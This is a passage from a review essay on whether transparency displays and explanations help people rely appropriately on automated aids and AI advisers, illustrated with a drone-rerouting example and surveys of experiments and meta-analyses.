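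Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because people saved time and effort without an overall loss of accuracy. That conclusion is fair for their experiment, but in other settings an independent check may be worth more than it seems. A calculator works from the facts of the mission, while a transparent display shows the aid's own reasoning. If the drone planner and its explanation both rely on a map that lacks a new crane, an operator is more likely to discover the crane by calling the building site than by reading the explanation.

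Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found a clearer harm in another vehicle experiment. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency strengthened people's bias towards the aid, lowered the share of wrong advice they refused and reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good plans from bad.

How closely people read such a display may depend on the aid's track record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Half saw only its final scores, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting a correct plan counted as a hit only if they got both right, which made it harder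 to score a hit by agreeing blindly.

Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the 65% reliable aid accepted fewer correct plans than those with the 90% reliable aid. This difference disappeared among people who could see the calculations, so transparency prevented some disuse of the less reliable aid when its plan was right. It did not prevent misuse of the more reliable aid. People with that aid refused 65% of wrong plans when they saw the calculations and 67% when they saw only the scores. With the less reliable aid, people who saw the calculations refused 76% of wrong plans.

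The refusal rates for the better aid are imprecise because each person saw at most 12 wrong plans. Still, they fit theories of supervisory monitoring, which predict that people look less often at information they expect to be of little use. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants ignored the calculations or read them without understanding them. Either way, the automation conundrum applies to the transparency display too.

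Explanations can raise people's trust in an aid without changing how often they accept its errors. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants rated their trust in an aid at 5.49 out of 7 when it gave an explanation and 5.03 when it did not. When the aid was wrong, they agreed with it 71% of the time, and the explanation did not affect this rate.

### Choice, reminders and unaided decisions

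People who skim information they are given might read it more carefully if they ask for it themselves. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The aid was now 80% reliable, and participants did 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display and 50 in which they could choose between them.

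When participants could choose, they selected high transparency on only about 41% of missions, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. In the first experiment, they chose it more for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Twelve people never chose it in that experiment, and 21 never did in the second. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than they were with either fixed display. In the first experiment, it also raised workload, perhaps because choosing is an extra task.

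With the fixed displays, high transparency in the first experiment raised the hit rate from 88% to 92%, but only because people became more willing to agree (c moved from −0.30 to −0.48). Their sensitivity did not change. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that two features of their procedure explained this result. They had shown participants the mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and they had mixed the two displays at random, which may have kept people from developing a routine for reading the fuller one. They removed both features in the second experiment. High transparency sped up decisions but again did not make use of the aid more accurate overall.

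Each participant saw only ten wrong plans among the 50 missions on each display, so these experiments could easily miss a modest effect. When the laboratory combined its vehicle studies to date, higher transparency did improve accuracy, speed up decisions, reduce workload and raise trust. The benefit seems real but small. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, from the same laboratory, found that higher transparency did not make up for a lack of time.

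In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software told people whose trust in the automated aid seemed inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. These reminders did not make their use of the aid more accurate or add to the benefit of high transparency.

A more radical remedy is to show the information without a recommendation, so that the person has to decide. Earlier studies had almost always combined the two. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated them by varying the amount of extra information and giving recommendations on only some missions. Without a recommendation, people were better at recognising inaccurate information, perhaps because they studied the display more closely, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer.

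More information by itself led to faster decisions, lower workload, and higher trust and usability ratings, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation. The trust and usability ratings alone would have suggested that the information helped with or without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes a trade-off in which a recommendation helps people reach the right answer in most cases but makes them less alert to the errors behind it.

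Information given before the task may work differently. In another experiment with Caskade, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which factors its algorithm used, including the rules of the road at sea, which generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. These students followed 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study where the algorithm ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%.

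This is one of the few results in which people did better both when the advice was good and when it was bad, and it supports Lyons's view that some transparency belongs in training. But the earlier study was not a proper control group, because the algorithm had changed as well as the instructions. Each participant also saw only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues contradict themselves on safety, reporting an improvement when they discuss this experiment and none in their general discussion. A better test would give the same algorithm to two groups and explain it to only one.

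### Nuclear operators, pilots and navigators

Most participants in this research were students or other members of the public. Only four of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people with experience of the task, and two of those used ordinary car drivers. The most informative exception is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope plant simulator.

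In the first two of the three experiments, operators ran the plant with the help of automatic controllers. The transparent version displayed each controller's activity next to the equipment it controlled and added more detailed displays and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, operators with this version responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported lower workload. The operators' own ratings of their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages gave the reason for a failure as well as naming the failed equipment.

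In the third experiment, a single automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators watched and stepped in if it was interrupted. Separate screens listed the agent's past and current actions, alerts and upcoming steps. These screens did not improve situation awareness, workload or success at the task. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information.

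Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. The experiment does not show whether they are right, because it differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. But it is the closest of the three to supervising an autonomous system, and oversight got worse. A drone operator could have the same trouble with a long log of the planner's decisions on a second monitor. A short reason beside the drone on the map would take less of the operator's attention away from the surrounding traffic.

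Greater transparency may also lead professionals to check a system's work less. In one of the reviewed studies, airline pilots worked as ground operators who had to find an alternative landing site for aircraft that could not reach their destination. A planner recommended a site, and the pilots judged whether it was sound. They verified the planner's recommendations less when it was more transparent. As with the paid calculator, checking less helps only when the plans are good.

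Studies of experts are more favourable overall. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite studies of automated driving, nuclear control and nautical navigation, and conclude that experts generally performed better with transparent automation. They also cite a caution from the navigation study (van de Merwe and colleagues, 2024) about adding information when decisions are urgent. They note that experts often supervise automation continuously instead of accepting or refusing a series of separate proposals. This limits how far the vehicle experiments apply to real control rooms.

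### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews of the evidence reach different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) found that transparency had promising effects on performance and situation awareness, without adding workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled a much larger set of studies and found that transparency improved accuracy. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence that transparency works as a general design principle.

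| | Evidence | Method | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 studies in safety-critical fields | Sorted results into better, worse or unchanged | Tends to improve for proposals and supervision, unclear for monitoring alone |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | Pooled effect sizes | Improves accuracy and speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible experiments, 10 of them in the main comparison | Pooled effect sizes | No firm evidence of an average improvement |

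Part of the difference comes from how they count results. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded the direction of each result because many studies reported too few statistics to combine. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A very small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one, yet it counts as "no effect" just as a large study would. A meta-analysis avoids this by giving more weight to precise results, but it has to leave out experiments that do not report the necessary figures.

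The studies also differ in what they compare. Rajabiyazdi's main analysis covered experiments that added one type of information to an otherwise identical display. Ten of the 30 experiments that measured task performance met that condition. A review that includes displays with several additions at once can find a larger benefit without contradicting Rajabiyazdi's result. Ten experiments also leave a wide margin of error. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi states that one cannot conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies, which is a weaker claim than saying it has no effect.

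Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how performance is measured. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency also made people depend more on automation. As with the hypothetical persuasive display, greater dependence can raise accuracy even when people catch no more of the aid's errors. A review that averages accuracy could therefore find a benefit where one that looked only at refusals of wrong advice would find none.

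Summaries can also lose detail. Van de Merwe and colleagues list an experiment with the Recommender aid as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate. The experiment appears to be the 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite as finding a lower rate of correct refusals and poorer sensitivity. Pharmer and colleagues describe Sargent's effect on accuracy as large in one passage and small to medium in another.

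The larger set of studies is better evidence that transparency often helps, but the stricter comparison gives more reason to doubt that the benefit is dependable. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, so the true average could be even lower. Bhaskara, in a review for the Australian defence department, had also noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

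Designers need to consider more than the average effect, because the effect varies between systems. If transparency improved performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the true effect varied between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4, transparency would make performance worse in about 23% of systems. Rajabiyazdi recommends using a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new system, rather than relying on the average alone. A delivery company would still have to test a new display on its own operators, with enough bad reroutes to see whether they catch more of them.

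## Do explanations of individual outputs make reliance better justified?

The vehicle aids used short calculations that designers could show on the screen. A machine-learning system may combine millions of learned numbers to produce one answer, which no operator could follow. Designers therefore often attach a separate explanation to each output. For drone 3's turn, the software might highlight the inputs that influenced the planner most (wind and battery charge), show a similar reroute from last week, state a rule such as "avoid the river in strong gusts", or display a written rationale of a sentence or two.

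An explanation of an individual output helps if it exposes a flaw that the operator can check. If the rationale is "shortest route over the empty lot on Mill Street", an operator who knows that a crane now stands there has a reason to cancel. But an explanation can also mislead, because people may take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. The explanation "strong wind on the planned line" could be true even if the chosen route leads into the crane.

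### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI systems in those studies were usually far better at the task than the participants. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone recognised them 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to defer to this AI, even an explanation with no useful content, would have raised their score.

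Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test either labeled 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and for the logic questions it was a one- or two-sentence argument written by a person. Each condition had about 100 participants.

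On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these larger effects mostly offset each other. This pattern suggests that explanations made people more willing to accept advice but little better at telling good advice from bad.

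The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with highlights than with its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could see these mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlighting phrases an expert picked by hand worked no better than highlighting phrases automatically. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design, which showed evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence was high and evidence for both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not help them find the right one. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert's adaptive highlights found the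 AI's assistance helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Making people think first

If people accept explained advice without examining it, a designer can try to make them think harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what doctors call cognitive forcing functions, which are techniques such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs that interrupt quick, intuitive judgement when someone is making a decision.

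The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and proposed replacing a different one. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each of four substitutes would save and how similar it would taste.

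In the plain designs, participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence percentage. The forcing designs made them either click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
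| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working alone chose correctly about half the time. With a plain explanation, that fell to 8%, and cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the loss. Forcing left overall accuracy unchanged. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people in the forcing designs chose correctly on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% in the plain designs. Forcing therefore seems to have reduced misuse but caused some disuse. That trade-off would not be worthwhile for recipes, though it might be for drones near cranes.

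Every participant who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the explanation made the bad advice more persuasive. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who chose both the best ingredient to remove and the best substitute from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

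### The effort of checking and the cost of a mistake

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting wrong advice is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, even if unconsciously. In many experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check.

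To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people in all. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. A written path ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but was tedious to trace, and people who received it did no better than people who saw no path. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

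One version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though each was shown only about three wrong exits. This is strong evidence that people reject an error when they can see it, but the experimenters knew the right exit and could make every error obvious. If a drone planner's map is missing a crane, the planner cannot mark where its route hits the crane.

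The account reduces to a short formula. Checking pays when

k < p × d × L

where k is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. Suppose 10% of reroutes are wrong, an uncaught one costs $50 on average, and a minute of the operator's time is worth $1. Accepting every reroute unchecked then loses $5 per reroute on average. If the operator can cancel a bad reroute at no cost, four ways of checking compare as follows:

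| Check | Cost | Errors caught | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route from scratch | $8.00 | 100% | $5.00 | −$3.00 |
| Compare a long written rationale with the map | $4.00 | 70% | $3.50 | −$0.50 |
| Glance at highlighted inputs (wind, battery) | $0.25 | 0% | $0.00 | −$0.25 |
| See the route drawn on this morning's aerial photograph | $1.00 | 90% | $4.50 | +$3.50 |

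Only the photograph is worth the operator's time. If planning from scratch took 30 seconds, the operator could do that instead, and the photograph would add little, as the highlighted path did in small mazes. If an uncaught error cost $500, which corresponds to the higher bonus, each check would save ten times as much, and even planning from scratch would be worthwhile. If the planner improved until only 1% of its reroutes were wrong, the photograph would save 45 cents and cost a dollar. By this calculation, an operator who then stopped looking would be behaving sensibly, so the automation conundrum can have a cause other than laziness.

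The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The operator makes the effort of checking, but the company and people on the ground suffer most of the loss from a collision. An operator who considers only their own effort and losses will check less than everyone else would want.

As an explanation of behaviour, the account could fit almost any result if we are free to guess how much effort and benefit people perceived. Buçinca's participants could easily have caught the AI's errors by comparing its list of recognised ingredients with the photograph, yet with the plain designs few did. The account can accommodate this by supposing that they saw little benefit in checking. The maze studies are more convincing because Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves changed the effort required and the rewards and, in most of the studies, registered their predictions in advance.

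### Can the person verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld had both worked on the Bansal study.

They illustrate this with two examples of highlighting. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Another AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but later calls the film terrible, so a reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

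Like the film example, most explanations of machine-learning outputs describe which inputs mattered. When an AI is wrong for a plausible reason, nothing in such an explanation looks wrong. A person who notices a bad reason may also reject an answer that happens to be correct. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the system reached its answer, which is difficult to determine for language models. The aerial photograph would help the drone operator find the crane even if the planner had never used the photograph. A faithful list of the planner's inputs might help an engineer repair the planner, but it would not help the operator find the crane.

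Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They sort the tasks by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether there was complementary performance, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| | Tasks | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | In all 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 24 | In 3, where people did as well without the explanation |

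The match looks perfect, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classify a written argument for an answer to a logic question as unverifiable, although a careful reader could check it. A stronger test would have independent judges rate each explanation before seeing the results.

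The experiments described above support a more modest version of the theory. In the maze studies, the written and highlighted paths both allowed verification, but only the highlighted one reduced overreliance, so the effort of verifying matters too. Fok and Weld accept this and describe verifiability as a spectrum. Buçinca's results suggest that even an easy check does little if people do not think to make it. The vehicle experiments also suggest this, since a careful participant could have found every error on the fuller display, but the share of wrong plans that people refused hardly changed. Bansal's book reviews fit the theory less well, because highlights helped people somewhat when the advice was wrong, even though they did not show which answer was correct.

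Finding an error also does not always reveal the right answer. If the suggested path runs through a wall, the person can reject it but still has to find the correct exit. Fok and Weld predict that if the task were to choose the nearest of three exits, showing a path to the recommended one would help little, while showing paths to all three would let people compare them. Similarly, a drone operator could judge a reroute more easily if the display also showed the best alternative and how much battery each would use.

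Fok and Weld also object to counting reliance as appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right, which they call outcome-graded reliance. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Accepting the advice would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told the two apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when people should expect it to do better than they would. The objection is sound for single decisions and for outcomes that are partly random. It applies less to acceptance rates over hundreds of reroutes with known errors, because luck largely averages out.

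Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. Alone, one of them is 80% accurate and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%, so the second person still makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first, even though both rely on the AI perfectly.

### Pooling the experiments

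Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention.

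That advice may be too sweeping. The average combines explanations that allow an easy check with many that do not, and Fok and Weld's table suggests that most explanations in the literature are of the unhelpful kind. Their theory therefore predicts an average near zero, but so does the view that explanations never help. Like the reviews of transparency, this one averages overall performance, which could hide losses when the AI's advice is wrong.

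The relative ability of people and the AI mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it on bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Fok and Weld similarly argue that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task. For example, an explanation that mentions a crane is more useful to an operator who knows the building site.

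The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of the work. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

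However, the finding on explanations has changed in *AutoAnalysis*, where experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than those without one. This may be because language models' written explanations contain more that people can check or learn from. But persuasion could produce the same result, as in the fake-review studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The comparison is also exploratory and made across different experiments, so other differences between them could account for the larger gains.

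Results for written rationales are also mixed in the older experiments. By a count of Fok and Weld's table, seven of the 29 tasks used written rationales. Four of those (trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, and two kinds of multiple-choice question with interactive rationales) allowed verification and produced complementary performance. The other three (share prices, logic questions and questions about long documents) did not allow verification. So an explanation is not useful or useless just because it is written. A fluent paragraph from a language model will help an operator most when it points to something they can look up. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a reason for caution, because its explanations did not make people override wrong advice more often.

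### Spacecraft and air traffic control

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, *Human Factors*, 2026) compares types of explanation by their effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Participants worked with an autonomous system in a simulator where conditions kept changing. This is closer to the drone operator's job than sorting reviews is, because conditions change while a person reads. Measuring preference separately from performance is useful because Bansal's participants liked explanations that did not make them more accurate. But none of these five outcomes is a measure of justified reliance.

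Another spaceflight experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had people diagnose spacecraft faults with an AI's help. Half of the scenarios were much more uncertain than the others, and people did worse on them. The most detailed explanations improved performance particularly in those uncertain scenarios. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument that uncertainty limits what anyone can verify, because they have in mind outcomes that nobody can know in advance, such as whether a borrower will default. A spacecraft fault has a definite cause, even when several causes fit the readings, and a detailed explanation may help a person tell those causes apart. The result also agrees with the maze studies, where explanations helped most on the hardest problems.

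Professional experience may change how people respond to explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compared student and experienced controllers. The students reported that AI had a greater effect on their work, and they were more willing to use it than the experienced controllers. These attitudes do not show which group would catch more errors, but they suggest that a company that tests its explanations only on trainees could overestimate how readily its experienced staff will use them.

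### What is wrong with deferring to a machine?

So far, the case against overreliance has rested on the errors that people let through. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that some overreliance is also wrong for other reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to do nothing because no cue appears, despite available evidence to the contrary. The paper distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not consult evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

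Suppose a camera on drone 3 shows the crane. An operator who accepts the reroute without looking at the picture shows weak automation bias. An operator who sees the crane and still accepts, assuming the planner must have allowed for it, shows strong automation bias. An operator with so many drones that nobody could have looked at the picture shows neither. In such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues place the fault in how the organisation uses the system.

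In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the healthy engine during an engine fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction. Only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

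Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence. They object to strong automation bias because the operator treats the machine as a higher authority. In their view this interferes with the operator's autonomy and with a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

This distinction matters for explanations because the two types need different remedies. The cost-of-checking account deals mainly with weak automation bias. Easier checks help people who would otherwise not look, but they do little for an operator who has already seen the crane. An explanation might even make matters worse by giving that operator a reason to discount the camera.

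The argument from duty is harder to assess. An operator can reasonably defer to a system against their own impression, as in Fok and Weld's example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Jovchevski and colleagues criticize only trust that exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, so they need not condemn deference in such a case. But an operator seldom knows exactly how reliable a system is in a given situation. A planner that is right about 99% of routes overall may be wrong about most routes near new cranes, and the camera picture is good evidence that this is such a case.

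Jovchevski and colleagues propose two remedies that add what they call epistemic friction. Reflection machines prompt people to reconsider their decision, and defeaters present reasons to doubt the system's output. Both resemble cognitive forcing, and Buçinca's results suggest that they would lead people to accept fewer errors but also to reject some good advice, so overall accuracy might not improve. People may also dislike them, since Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones.

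Researchers who still see promise in explanations want to change what they contain. Fok and Weld describe systems that present evidence for and against several options without recommending any, so that the person has to decide. Bansal's two-sided highlights only partly tested this idea, because they came with a recommendation. In a pilot study, they increased acceptance of wrong answers less than one-sided highlights did, but people using them were slightly less accurate overall.

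Explaining consequences may help with the concern about duty. In experiments on morally sensitive decisions, Verhagen found signs that people took on more moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences. For the drone operator, the message might be, "This route passes 20 metres above a building site, and the map is a month old." This gives the operator something to check on the camera and shows who could be hurt if nobody checks.

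## Can operators predict what the system will do and where it will fail?

A warning that the planner's map is a month old helps the operator judge more than one reroute. The operator can also expect trouble near any recent building site before the planner proposes a route there. An operator who can foresee problems knows which drones to watch and which to leave alone.

"Predictability" covers three abilities. The first is foreseeing the system's next action, for instance that drone 3 will turn north when the wind rises. The second is inferring the system's goal from its behaviour, such as working out from the turn that drone 3 is heading for the northern landing pad. The third is knowing which cases the system gets wrong, such as routes near new cranes. An operator can have one ability without the others. After months of watching, they might forecast every turn and still not know that the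 drone's map lacks the new cranes.

### Testing people's predictions

An experimenter can test whether people can predict a system's actions by describing situations and asking what the system will do in each. The situations have to be new, because people may remember what the system did in old ones. The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the planner reroutes a drone in 20 of 100 situations. Someone who always answers "no reroute" is right 80% of the time. An operator who predicts 15 of the 20 reroutes, and wrongly predicts 10 others, is right 85% of the time. The operator scores only five points higher, even though always answering "no reroute" takes no knowledge of the planner.

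To test whether people can infer a goal, experimenters show them the start of a movement and ask where it is heading. They record how soon people answer correctly and how sure they are. To test whether people know when the system will fail, experimenters ask them whether it will get a case right, or let them bet on it by accepting or overriding its answer.

Operators can understand how a system works without knowing where it fails. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people received different descriptions of a writing assistant and then used it to write cover letters. The assistant occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. People whose description gave them a structural mental model (roughly, an idea of how the assistant works inside) understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study is small, but it suggests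 that operators should not be trained only on how a system works, such as how its planner computes a route.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* also concludes that people need to analyse the system's behaviour as well as understand the technology. In its survey of people who had played a game with an AI partner, frequent winners had better estimates of the partner's abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning may have shown them more of what the partner could do.

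### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to explain the difference between moving predictably and making a goal clear. People write a diary in their usual quick hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the text. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but observers can't tell at first which object it will take. If the arm first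 swings away from the wrong object, the movement is less expected but reveals the goal sooner.

Their model of the observer starts from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand. For the middle term, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement and find a path exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If we count only the cheapest way of completing each path, the middle term becomes

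P(path so far | goal) ∝ exp(−extra cost)

where the extra cost is the cost so far, plus the cheapest cost from here to the goal, minus the cheapest cost of the whole trip from the start.

Suppose drone 3 has to divert to one of two landing pads, and the operator thinks both equally likely. The planner has chosen the east pad.

| Start of the flight | Extra cost if heading east | Extra cost if heading west | Probability of east |
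|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 0 | 0.1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.905) = 52% |
| Exaggerated swing to the east | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.819 ÷ (0.819 + 0.301) = 73% |

The operator can infer almost nothing about the destination from the straight start, because it would be nearly as good a way to reach the west pad. The swing makes the destination clearer because it would be a wasteful way to go west, but its cost is 0.2 higher. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−cost), so the swing makes the flight about 18% less predictable.

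The operator's prior beliefs also affect the prediction. If nine in ten diversions go to the west pad, the same swing raises the operator's estimate of the probability of an east pad diversion from 10% to only 23%.

Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a path could stray from the expected one. Within this limit, which they call a trust region, novice observers found the robot's goal significantly easier to read. Beyond it, the motion confused them and they became less confident about the robot's goal. The formula does not predict this drop, probably because it considers only the listed goals, whereas a person who sees a drone loop far to the east may suspect a fault or an unlisted destination.

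*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent and comfortable when people and a robot worked together on a physical task. This result is more relevant to people who share a space with a robot than to a remote operator, who can read a drone's destination on a screen without the drone taking a detour to signal it. A building crew wondering whether a drone is coming towards them doesn't have that screen, so for them legible motion could justify using some extra battery power.

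The model is relevant to remote operators because it depends on what the observer thinks the robot is minimising. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding this out for each observer a key challenge. If the operator thinks the planner minimises distance when it is avoiding wind, a flight to the east pad that curves west around a gust will look like a flight to the west pad. Showing the wind on the map would correct the mistake, so an explanation can help operators predict what the system will do.

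### Learning where a system fails

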